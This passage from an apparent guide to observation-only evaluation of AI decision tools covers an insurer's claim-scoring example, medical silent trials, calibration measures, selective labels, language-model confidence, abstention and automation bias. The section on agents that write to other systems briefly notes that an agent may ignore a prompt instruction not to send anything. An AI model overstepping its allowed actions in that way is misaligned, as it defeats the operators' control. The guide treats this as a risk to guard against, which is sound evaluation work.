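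The 0.85 comes from the same scans the team used to find the fault, so the second trial, with 711 kidney observations from 202 patients, was the fairer test. The AUROC recovered completely, but specificity did not. Of the 636 observations in which the kidney did not need surgery, the model wrongly flagged about 293, and only one flag in five was correct. The team had set the threshold to miss few obstructed kidneys, but a clinic using the model at that setting would have had to deal with the false alarms. The confidence intervals are also too narrow, because the analysis treated repeated scans of the same child as independent.

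A modern model could fail in the same way, because the fault lay in the connection between the model and the hospital's images. The insurer can check for this on the first day by sending a few closed claims from testing through the live connection. If their scores differ from those in testing, the connection has altered the input.

### Newer runs in British hospitals

*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller drop in performance at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. The model predicts on admission whether a child with a heart condition will stay for up to three days or for longer. It ran on 1,052 admissions from January to June 2024, without staff seeing its predictions. Its accuracy was 88% on past cases and 77.6% live.

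Rigny and colleagues describe the live results as consistent with the earlier tests. That seems generous, because errors rose from about 12 in 100 admissions to 22. A different balance of long and short stays does not explain the rise, because accuracy fell for both. The model recognised 82% of long stays, down from 91%, and 70% of short stays, down from 79%. The hospital might still find the model useful for planning beds, but it should plan with the lower accuracy seen in live use.

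The chest X-ray project in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* ran a commercial tool at seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester, where it examined 13,802 X-rays that family doctors had requested in June and July 2024. The tool can detect 124 kinds of abnormality, and each hospital must decide which of them should move an X-ray up the reporting queue. The team compared three lists:

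| List of abnormalities | Known cancers flagged | All referred X-rays flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 18 most strongly associated with cancer | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| All 41 rated high priority | 97.3% | 37.9% |
| 32 chosen by clinicians | 95.9% | 21.6% |

The last column comes from the hidden run, which showed how much of the queue each list would move forward on real referrals. The trusts used the findings in their safety case, the document that sets out why a health system is safe to use.

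The team did not follow the patients in the run to find out who had cancer. It assumed that 1% did, and took the detection rates from a separate set of 1,282 past patients. That set included only cancers where the original radiologist had reported an abnormality, so it cannot show whether the tool finds cancers that radiologists miss. The team also used the same data to choose the final list and to report the results. This may be acceptable for setting a queue, but it would not be enough for a tool that decides which X-rays a radiologist never reads.

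### Uneven practice and the CANAIRI project

Teams use hidden runs for different purposes and report them differently. Among the 18 studies El Arab and colleagues reviewed, the Toronto team ran its model silently before any clinical use, while another group withheld the output of a model it had already deployed in order to monitor the model. El Arab and colleagues conclude that silent evaluation is "methodologically variable and not yet standardised". Ethical oversight varies too. The Manchester trusts treated their run as a service evaluation that needed no formal ethical approval, whereas Longo and colleagues expect an ethics board to review this stage, usually by an expedited route.

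Observation-only, or "silent", evaluation is spreading. Campanella and colleagues cite a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), a review led by its researchers found that some trials measured things of no clinical use and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. There were no formal guidelines.

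The same researchers are trying to write guidance through CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, led by Melissa McCradden, a co-author of the Toronto trial. Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI takes flight* (2025) says that the project grew out of McCradden's work at the Toronto hospital and had a steering group of 30. The project is collecting examples of current practice, surveying experts to produce the guidance, and preparing material for patients, clinicians and developers.

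CANAIRI recommends that hidden runs test more than accuracy. Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI* uses the term "translational trial" for a run that also examines how people would work with the tool, what it costs and whether it is lawful. McCradden and colleagues add local fairness checks and patient engagement. The Toronto team did some of this. It found that the software produced a prediction in less than a minute and that 68% of the 44 families who answered a questionnaire supported the use of AI in their care.

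McCradden calls the silent trial an "algorithm graveyard" because so many models fail there, and would like it to become mandatory. The Toronto result shows why, but the case for requiring silent trials still rests mainly on examples like this one. A comparison between projects that ran a silent trial and projects that went straight to a careful live pilot would be stronger evidence.

### Agents that write to other systems

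Observation-only mode is harder to apply to an agent than to a scoring tool, because an agent's output is an action, which can't be hidden as easily as a score. Suppose the insurer's next tool emails customers for missing invoices and updates their claim files. If the insurer allows these actions, the run is no longer observation-only. But blocking them all leaves part of the tool untested.

GitHub distinguishes two approaches. In staged mode, the agent only lists the actions it would take, and people judge whether they are sensible. In shadow evaluation, the agent does write, but to a safe target outside the production system. GitHub's use of the term "shadow evaluation" is narrower than the medical one.

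Staged mode is enough when the main worry is bad decisions. The insurer would see that the agent was proposing to ask for an invoice the customer had already sent. It would probably not see what happens when two copies of the agent pick up the same claim, since each proposal looks reasonable by itself. If both ran on a test copy of the claims system with a dummy mailbox, the insurer would find two emails to the same customer. A test copy also shows whether the agent has the right permissions and whether its updates leave the file in a proper state.

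Neither method covers everything. An agent that works in several steps reacts to the results of its earlier actions, so a preview becomes unrealistic after the first blocked action. A test copy solves this for database updates but not for emails, because customers won't reply to messages sent to a dummy mailbox. The insurer should also enforce the block through the agent's access rights, because the agent may not follow an instruction in the prompt not to send anything. Even reading data can have effects, for example if a query to an outside database leaves a mark on a customer's credit file.

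### When the hidden output contains a warning

In a hidden run, unlike a test on past cases, the tool may be right about someone who could still be helped. With the homelessness model, 17 people whom the existing process missed would have received assistance. In Manchester, some X-rays that the analysis counted as false positives may show undiagnosed cancers.

Medical researchers face a similar problem with experimental tests that may reveal whether an unresponsive patient is conscious. *Ethical Considerations in Clinical Trials for Disorders of Consciousness* finds a strong ethical case for routinely telling families and clinicians the results, even inconclusive ones, because withholding them may go against patients' interests and autonomy. It also acknowledges that disclosure can spoil the study, confuse people, and create false hope or false despair, and that some patients may not want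 to know. Doctors interviewed for *Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice* raised the possibility that AI would find unexpected risks in a heart recording. The study notes that a patient tested for chest pain may never have agreed to a search for future disease.

The best defence of withholding a tool's output is that nobody yet knows whether its flags are reliable warnings. The first Toronto model flagged every kidney, so passing on its results would have alarmed every family needlessly. The Manchester tool was better, but the team estimated that only one flagged X-ray in 23 would show cancer. Clinicians there were also reporting X-rays as usual, so patients whose flags were withheld still got their reports, though later than they could have. This defence weakens as good results come in, which is a reason to set an end date and keep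 the observation-only period no longer than the evidence requires.

Delayed review is a compromise in which handlers decide each claim without the tool's help and, after a set interval, an independent reviewer looks at the cases where the tool disagreed. The handlers and the tool can still be compared fairly because the handlers' decisions are already on record. A week's delay does little harm at the insurer, which can still correct a payment, but would be far too long in intensive care.

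For urgent cases, the plan can include an emergency disclosure rule. If the score passes a very high mark and the possible harm is serious and preventable, the tool alerts an independent expert, who checks the case and contacts the person in charge of it. This unblinds the cases on which the tool is most confident. Suppose the rule discloses nine bad claims a week, six of which handlers would have caught anyway. If analysts credit handlers with all nine, the handlers' catch rate rises from 50 of 70 to 53 of 70. If analysts drop the nine, the tool's rate falls from 56 of 70 (80%) to 47 of 61 (77%), because the dropped claims are the ones it caught most easily.

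The insurer can avoid most of this by disclosing the tool's warning about a claim after the handler has recorded a decision but before the claim is paid. Both original catch rates then remain valid. Later outcomes still change because the insurer has acted on the warning, and handlers who hear about these cases may start to guess what the tool looks for.

Either arrangement requires the team to know whose case it is. The Manchester team anonymised its data before analysis, which protected patients' privacy but meant that an analyst who spotted a likely cancer would have had no name to pass on. An organisation that wants the option of warning people has to keep a protected link between each result and the person from the first day of the run.

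## Checking calibration and error rates before anyone sees the output

After four weeks in observation-only mode, the insurer has scores for 4,000 claims. Auditors reviewed every claim and found 280 that needed a manual check. Before handlers see the scores in a pilot, analysts should check whether the scores, read as probabilities, match the share of claims that needed a manual check, and how often the flags are wrong.

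### A reliability table

A reliability table groups cases by score and compares each group's average score with the share of cases that turned out positive. The insurer's might look like this:

| Score | Claims | Average score | Needed a check | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | 1,404 | 0.10 | 12 | 0.9% |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | 2,000 | 0.23 | 44 | 2.2% |
| 0.30 to 0.50 | 145 | 0.40 | 7 | 4.8% |
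| 0.50 to 0.70 | 100 | 0.56 | 9 | 9.0% |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 86 | 0.80 | 20 | 23.3% |
| Above 0.90 | 265 | 0.97 | 188 | 70.9% |

The scores are far too high. A handler who saw a score of 0.56 would think the claim was probably bad, but only 9 of the 100 claims in that row were bad.

The tool still ranks claims well. The observed rate rises from row to row, and the AUROC is about 0.90. The four rows above the tool's threshold of 0.30 contain 224 of the 280 bad claims and 372 of the 3,720 sound ones, so sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 90%, as in the test on past claims.

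A model can have a high AUROC and still give inaccurate probabilities, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although even a woman at very high risk would then appear not to need advanced surgery. In a test on 894 women, ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91, but 23% more tumours were malignant than it predicted.

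### Four summary measures and what they miss

Calibration-in-the-large compares the observed number of bad claims with the number expected from the scores. The insurer's scores add up to 1,040 expected bad claims and 280 were observed, so the ratio of observed to expected is 280 ÷ 1,040, or 0.27, where the ideal is 1. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in this ratio, so a tool whose scores were too high for burst pipes and too low for thefts could still reach 1.

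The calibration slope measures whether the scores are too spread out or too bunched. It uses log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and analysts estimate it by fitting this line to the record:

log-odds that a claim is bad = a + b × log-odds of its score

The slope, b, should ideally be 1. The scores are too extreme if it is lower and not extreme enough if it is higher. The insurer's slope is about 1 even though every row's scores are too high, because the slope doesn't measure the overall level, which is reflected in a.

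Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between score and observed rate across the rows, weighted by the number of claims in each. Here it is 0.19, and more than half of that comes from the second row, whose claims the tool does not flag. ECE does not show whether scores are too high or too low, and it changes with how the claims are grouped into rows. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that ECE can also be zero for a model that does not distinguish between cases. For example, a tool would have an ECE of zero if it gave all 4,000 claims a score of 0.07, the overall observed rate.

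The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting a bad claim as 1 and a sound one as 0. If every claim had its row's average score, the insurer's Brier score would be 0.081. Giving every claim 0.07 would score a better 0.065, so on this measure the raw scores are worse than having no tool. The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration, but it also depends on how predictable the cases are. If half the claims were bad, giving every claim the correct average of 0.5 would score 0.25 instead of 0.065. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) warns against reading a low score as proof of good calibration or comparing scores across populations.

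Hoessly also describes a case where a worrying model gets the better Brier score. If an event has a 10% chance of happening, a forecast of 0% has an expected score of 0.1, and a forecast of 25% has 0.1125 (lower is better). The insurer might well prefer the 25% forecast, since the 0% forecast would rule out a real danger.

A tool can still rank cases while failing on several of these measures. *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models* reports on models that predict which pathogens a patient with a respiratory infection has. Across 18 pathogens, the average calibration slope was 0.41, so the probabilities were much too extreme. The average Brier score was 0.0838, compared with 0.0847 for predicting the pathogen's overall prevalence for every patient.

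Van Calster and colleagues therefore treat the calibration plot, a graph of the reliability table with confidence intervals, as the key tool. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* recommends adding the slope and the observed-to-expected ratio, ideally for important subgroups too. It advises against the older Hosmer-Lemeshow test because the result depends on arbitrary groups and sample size and does not show the size or direction of the error.

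### Correcting for a changed base rate

The pattern in the insurer's table comes from the training data. Bad claims are rare, so the supplier trained the tool on equal numbers of bad and sound ones, but only 7% of claims in live use are bad.

Of every 100 training claims that score 0.56, 56 are bad and 44 are sound. Bad claims make up 50% of the training data but only 7% of live data, so the 56 shrink to 56 × 7/50 = 7.8. Sound claims rise from 50% to 93%, so the 44 grow to 44 × 93/50 = 81.8. The share of bad claims at that score in live data is therefore 7.8 ÷ (7.8 + 81.8), or about 9%.

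The general formula follows from Bayes' theorem. The odds that a claim is bad equal the base-rate odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often claims with those features occur among bad claims than among sound ones. If the likelihood ratio is the same in training and live use, dividing one equation by the other removes it:

live odds = score odds × (live base-rate odds ÷ training base-rate odds)

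For a score of 0.56, the score odds are 0.56 ÷ 0.44 = 1.27. The live base-rate odds are 0.07 ÷ 0.93 = 0.075, and the training odds are 1. Multiplying the score odds by the live odds and dividing by the training odds gives 0.096, which is a probability of 0.096 ÷ 1.096, or 8.7%. The same calculation turns 0.23 into 2.2% and 0.97 into 70.9%, in line with the observed rates. In a real record, the observed rates would scatter around the corrected values.

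| Measure | Original scores | Corrected scores | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed ÷ expected | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Calibration slope | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| ECE | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.081 | 0.035 | Lower is better |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |

The correction works only if the base rate alone has changed. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this a prior probability shift, in which the proportions of the classes change but the cases within each class look the same as before. A hailstorm that brought in a new kind of bad claim would violate this assumption.

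Whether the formula works also depends on how the supplier balanced the training data. According to *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), the formula suits random undersampling, which discards some of the common cases at random. It failed after SMOTE, which creates extra rare cases by blending existing ones, because the created cases differ from real ones. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) adds that the formula does not account for errors in the original model, so it may work poorly even after undersampling.

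A correction can match the new total and still be wrong. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) shows that more than one transformation can hit the same target. The insurer could also bring the average to 7% by multiplying every score by 0.27, but a score of 0.97 would then become 26%, although 71% of those claims are bad.

### Recalibrating and setting a new threshold

If the insurer doesn't know how the supplier balanced the data, or the formula doesn't fit, it can estimate the correction from its own record. Logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling, converts every score using the a and b from the line used for the calibration slope. It preserves the order of the claims, so it cannot improve the ranking. Isotonic regression, which is more flexible, fits a series of steps that never go down as the score rises. It was the only method that repaired calibration in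 *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*.

The threshold has to change with the scores. If the insurer corrected the scores but left the threshold at 0.30, the tool would flag only claims that originally scored above about 0.85 and would miss many more bad ones.

The new threshold should be based on what errors cost. If a manual check costs $12 and finding a bad claim saves $400, a check pays for itself when the probability of a bad claim is above 12 ÷ 400, or 3%. This threshold is about 0.29 on the original scale, so the tool would flag almost the same claims as before.

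Managers might add $16 to the cost of each check for the annoyance of an honest customer who has to wait, which raises the threshold to 28 ÷ 400, or 7%. That corresponds to 0.50 on the original scale, so claims in the third row of the reliability table are no longer checked. The insurer avoids 145 checks worth $4,060 but misses seven more bad claims worth $2,800. Reasonable people can disagree about such costs, and Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from different countries gave thresholds between 5% and 40% for ADNEX.

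A target such as "catch 90% of bad claims" leaves out these costs. To catch 252 of the 280, the insurer might have to lower the threshold to 2% and flag 1,740 claims instead of 596. The extra 1,144 checks would cost $13,728 at $12 each, and would save $11,200 by finding 28 more bad claims.

The recalibration and the threshold then need testing on new claims, because analysts fitted both to these 4,000. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, show how often a threshold performs worse than expected on new data. They tested language models that return a probability for each possible decision, and some simpler models, on six tasks such as blocking harmful messages. Each threshold had to keep the share of harmful items among those let through below a fixed limit.

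| How they chose the threshold | Share of thresholds over budget on new data | Average overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the scores as true probabilities | 42% | 7.1 points |
| Pick the most useful threshold that met the budget on a first sample | 52% | 1.2 points |
| Require a statistical test on the first sample | 7.8% | 0.1 points |

The third method, Learn Then Test, tests candidate thresholds in an order fixed beforehand and stops at the first failure. A threshold passes only if an error count as low as the one observed would be unlikely if the true error rate were over budget. For the insurer, 56 of the 3,404 unflagged claims were bad, or 1.6%. If the true rate were 2%, a count of 56 or fewer would come up about 8% of the time, so a budget of 2% passes at the 10% level that Messoudi and Mansar used. A budget of 1.8% fails, even though the observed rate is lower, because a count of 56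 or fewer would come up about 27% of the time if the true rate were 1.8%.

However, the method often finds no acceptable threshold. It found none in 129 of 282 settings, even though the budgets there were between 5% and 50%, much looser than the insurer's. The guarantee also no longer holds if live cases differ from the sample.

Either change creates a new version, so the observation period starts again. The insurer could save time by fitting the correction on the first two weeks of the record and testing it on the last two, but that would leave only about 140 bad claims for the test.

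### What 280 bad claims can support

The calculation that set the length of the run also gives the margin of error for sensitivity, and it again uses only the bad claims. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard error as √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the sensitivity and n is the number of positive cases. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error. If the tool caught 90% of 280 bad claims, the margin would be 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 280), or about 3.5 percentage points.

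The margin of error is much wider for a subgroup. If 30 of the bad claims came from people who claim on paper and the tool caught 27 of them, sensitivity would again be 90%, but the margin would be about 11 points either way. That range extends above 100%, so the simple formula is unreliable here. A better method, the Wilson interval, gives 74% to 97%.

Comparing groups is harder still. Suppose the tool catches 24 of the 30 bad paper claims (80%) and 228 of the 250 other bad claims (91%). The difference of 11 points has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the insurer can't tell whether the tool is worse for people who claim on paper. It would be wrong to report that the tool had passed a fairness check.

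If auditors find nothing wrong with 300 low-scoring claims, the true rate of bad ones could still be about 1%, since a 1% rate would produce 300 clean claims about 5% of the time. According to Messoudi and Mansar, ruling out an error rate of α with a 5% chance of being wrong takes ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − α) cases without an error, which is 299 cases for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. An insurer that wanted to pay 500 low-scoring claims a week without a handler after 300 clean checks would have to accept that up to five of those 500 might be bad.

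Checking calibration takes more cases than estimating a single error rate because it covers the whole range of scores. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, cite a rule of thumb of at least 200 positive and 200 negative cases for a calibration curve, but prefer to calculate the number needed for each model and setting. They simulated 100 studies of a perfectly calibrated COVID-19 model, each with 100 patients. Among patients with an estimated risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about 0% to 30% across the studies.

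The insurer's 280 bad claims meet the rule of thumb, but the estimates in single rows remain uncertain. The 9% in the row around 0.56 has a 95% interval of about 5% to 16%. The slope is also hard to estimate precisely. In simulations of a model for diagnosing blood clots, *External validation of clinical prediction models* found that the slope's 95% interval was on average 0.33 wide, even with 200 positive cases.

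### When only investigated claims have known outcomes

The insurer paid auditors to check all 4,000 claims. Without the audit, it would have known the outcome only for the claims that handlers pulled. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) calls this the problem of selective labels. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from credit, financial auditing, medical testing and child welfare.

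The full audit shows what the insurer would have missed:

| | Handler pulled for a check | Handler passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flagged | 208 (168 bad) | 388 (56 bad) | 596 (224 bad) |
| Tool did not flag | 112 (32 bad) | 3,292 (24 bad) | 3,404 (56 bad) |
| Total | 320 (200 bad) | 3,680 (80 bad) | 4,000 (280 bad) |

If outcomes were known only for the 320 claims that handlers pulled, the tool's sensitivity would appear to be 84% (168 of 200) instead of 80%. Five in eight of those claims are bad, so recalibrating on them would push the probabilities far too high. If every other claim were treated as sound, the 56 bad claims that the tool found and handlers missed would count as false alarms, and the share of correct flags would appear to be 28% instead of 38%.

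Analysts sometimes try to correct such a record by giving more weight to investigated cases that resemble the uninvestigated ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two conditions under which analysts can recover error rates. Among cases that look alike in the data, the choice to investigate must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of case must have some chance of being investigated. Handlers break the first condition when they investigate a claim because the customer sounded evasive on the phone, which isn't in the tool's data. They break the second if they never investigate claims under $100.

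A random audit meets both conditions by design. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on AI-assigned labels in statistical research, recommends reading all flagged records, those where another source disagrees, and a random sample of the rest.

At the insurer, auditors would check the 708 claims that the tool flagged or handlers pulled, and one in four of the remaining 3,292. If they find 6 bad claims among those 823, each stands for four, so the estimate for the remaining claims is 24. Adding the 256 found among the 708 gives an estimated total of 280, and auditors have read 1,531 files instead of 4,000. Somebody should shuffle the files so that auditors cannot tell which ones the tool flagged.

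Checking only a sample makes the estimate less precise. With 6 found in a one-in-four sample, the true number could be from about 11 to 48, which puts the tool's sensitivity on these claims between 74% and 84%. *Who Is the Regression About?* includes a similar example, in which a pilot audit of 400 records contained only four misses, too few to reach a verdict with its method.

Random audits are harder when the only way to learn the outcome is to change the decision. For example, a bank can find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan only by making the loan.

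### Outcomes that have not arrived

Some audits will still be open when the analysis is due, and counting those claims as sound would bias the results. Suppose 3,900 claims have results, and the tool flagged 208 of the 260 bad ones, a sensitivity of 80%. Another 100 claims are still open, of which it flagged 40. If those 40 turn out bad and the other 60 sound, sensitivity will be 248 of 300, or 83%. If the 40 turn out sound and the 60 bad, it will be 208 of 320, or 65%. Open claims are only 2.5% of the total, but they add more uncertainty to the sensitivity estimate than chance variation does.

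Neither extreme is likely, but managers can use the range to judge whether they can decide now. If even 65% would justify a pilot, they do not need to wait.

Outcomes that take months need a fixed horizon, such as "known to be bad within 90 days of the claim", and the analysis should include only claims at least that old. *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) reports that, among 4,902 users with a full year of follow-up, 6.0% made the transition the model was predicting within that year. Across the whole group, 12.1% did so eventually. A probability calibrated for one of these figures would be badly wrong for the other, so the score's definition should state the horizon.

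### Why disagreement with staff is not the same as error

Staff decisions are a tempting substitute for outcomes because they exist for every case. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives the example of a child maltreatment hotline, whose records include a staff decision for every call but an outcome only for the calls staff followed up.

The insurer's tool and handlers disagreed on 500 claims. Only the tool flagged 388 of these, and only a handler pulled the other 112. According to the audit, handlers were right about 364 and the tool about 136. If analysts had treated the handlers' decisions as the truth, they would have counted all 500 as errors by the tool. They would also have put its sensitivity at 65%, because it flagged 208 of the 320 claims that handlers pulled.

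Agreement does not prove accuracy either. The tool and the handlers agreed on 3,500 claims but were both wrong about 64 of them. Both picked out 40 sound claims and missed 24 bad ones, and a review of disagreements alone would find none of these errors.

Auditors' mistakes can look like the tool's. Mishra and Gorana (2021), in *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, compared speech recognition for urban and rural speakers in India. Poor reference transcripts produced an apparent difference between the two groups, which disappeared after careful correction. The insurer could have a second auditor recheck a random sample of claims. Rechecking only the claims where the tool seems wrong can only improve its measured results, because errors in the tool's favour stay in the record.

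### Stated confidence in language models

Suppose the insurer also tries a language model that takes a claim's documents and outputs "check" or "pay", with a probability that the answer is right. Analysts can put these probabilities in a reliability table too, but should separate the "check" answers from the "pay" answers. If 93% of claims should be paid, a model that output "pay" for every claim with 93% confidence would be perfectly calibrated but would find no bad claims.

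Language models are often overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and found an average stated confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. The models were underconfident on easy tests and overconfident on hard ones. When they had to guess someone's age at death to within a year, they were 34% confident but had a 10% chance of being right. An average over all claims could therefore hide overconfidence on the unusual ones.

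ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions three times each. Five models had worse Brier scores than someone who guessed at random and always gave a confidence of 25%. The paper also stresses that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but that is weak evidence, since the two models in question both had a Brier score of 0.103 and the Brier score does not measure calibration alone. Its treatment of refusals is worth copying. The researchers scored each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would flatter models that refuse the hardest questions.

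Newer models that return probabilities directly also need checking for each task. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), the error rate among answers given a probability of at least 90% ranged from 1.7% for one model to 12.8% for another. Messoudi and Mansar found that the model Jev had an expected calibration error of 0.03 when moderating messages and 0.29 when filtering scientific documents.

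Poorly calibrated scores can still be useful. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) tested older models, including GPT-4o, on 316 tasks that involved predicting outcomes from data tables. The scores were often consistently too high or too low, but the more extreme ones still tended to be more accurate. Recalibrating on the insurer's own claims may fix this kind of consistent error.

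The wording of the confidence prompt also affects the confidence a model reports. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, kept two models' answers fixed and asked for confidence in different words with the same meaning. The rewording moved the reported confidence across a threshold of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of answers. The study used only 99 questions, but it supports treating the confidence prompt as part of the tool's version and retesting whenever the prompt changes.

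### Repeated answers

Analysts can also measure uncertainty by running the same claim several times and seeing how often the answers agree. They can treat the share of runs that answer "check" as a score and build a reliability table from it. The unanimous answers matter most, because an organisation would be inclined to trust them without review.

A model can give the same answer each time it is asked a question and still be wrong. Meyer and colleagues generated three extra answers to each question for two models. All three repeated the original mistake for four of the nine questions one model got wrong, and for two of the eight the other got wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions. On 77% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those repeated answers were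 wrong. GPT-4.1 is an old model and the questions were very hard, so the insurer should not expect the same figure.

Reasoning does not remove the problem. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran the same Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. The models also made fewer mistakes, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. For the insurer, a reasoning model may be wrong about fewer claims, but rerunning it may be a poor way to find the remaining errors.

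### Abstention

A language model can also leave a case to a person. *GLiDE* (2026) distinguishes two ways to do this. With deferral, the organisation sets a confidence threshold and sends every case below it to staff. With explicit abstention, "I don't know" is one of the model's possible answers, and it learns during training when to give it. An organisation can use both.

Coverage is the share of cases a model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A model that answers 3,200 of 4,000 claims and gets 64 wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 2%. Another model that answers 2,400 of them may have a selective risk of 1.5% only because it skipped more of the hard claims. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares methods at the same coverage. An insurer could do the same by raising the first model's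 threshold for answering until it also answered 2,400 claims, then comparing the error rates.

The test should include claims that nobody could decide from the file, for example because the only invoice is unreadable. Reasoning models may do badly on these. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested models on unanswerable questions and, as *PhantomBench* (2026) summarises it, found that training for reasoning made them worse at abstaining. The insurer also needs a rule for hedged replies. *AbstentionBench* counts a reply as an abstention if it expresses enough uncertainty or points out what is wrong with the question, but the insurer has to decide whether to pay.

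Finally, analysts have to track the outcomes of claims that the model defers to staff. *READY or Not* (2026) argues that an abstention rate alone cannot show whether a deployment is acceptable, because it leaves out what happens to those cases. If handlers get 80 of the 800 deferred claims wrong, the process makes 144 errors in 4,000 claims, or 3.6%, and more than half of those errors come from the deferred claims.

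## Designing a limited live pilot

After the observation-only run, the insurer knows which claims its tool would flag but not what handlers will do with the flags. In the audit of 4,000 claims, handlers caught 200 of the 280 bad ones, and the tool flagged 224, including 56 that handlers missed. The result of combining them depends on the handlers:

| What handlers do | Bad claims caught, of 280 |
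|---|---|
| Ignore the flags | 200 (71%) |
| Read every claim as before and check every flag | 256 (91%) |
| Check every flag and stop reading other claims | 224 (80%) |
| Stop reading other claims and dismiss a quarter of the flags | 168 (60%) |

The same tool could raise the catch rate by 20 percentage points or lower it by 11. A live pilot can show which figure is closer to the actual effect, and whether the insurer pays fewer bad claims as a result.

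### Over-reliance and alert fatigue

Over-reliance, or automation bias, means accepting a tool's output despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) takes its clearest estimate of this from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The system was simulated, so the size of the effect may differ in real clinics.

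Training people about AI does not stop its errors from misleading them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians with 20 hours of such training diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored 73% for their reasoning, while the others scored 85%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 20.

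Both groups received advice, so the trial can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes an experiment in which wrong advice lowered the accuracy of 223 health professionals below its unaided level, which suggests that bad advice is worse. The review also reports that explanations do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

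A warning about the particular case may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) gave 72 physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it is unclear which helped. A mistake that all three models shared would get a green light.

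Most of this evidence comes from prepared cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) argues that the value of diagnostic AI may also depend on how its output enters the doctor's work, which is a reason to measure over-reliance in the pilot. The insurer can measure it using the bad claims that its tool does not flag. Handlers working alone caught 32 of 56 such claims, or 57%. A 13-week pilot should produce about 91 of them for handlers who see the tool's flags and about 91 for handlers who do not. If handlers without flags catch 52 and handlers with flags catch 36, the gap is 18 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14. For this comparison, the tool must also score the claims of handlers who do not see its output.

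Alert fatigue is the opposite problem, in which people dismiss alerts without reading them. Five in eight of the insurer's flags are false alarms, so some dismissals are right. A rise in the share of correct flags that handlers dismiss, say from 5% in the second week to 20% in the tenth, is therefore a better warning sign than a rise in total dismissals.

### Who sees the output, with what authority and for how long

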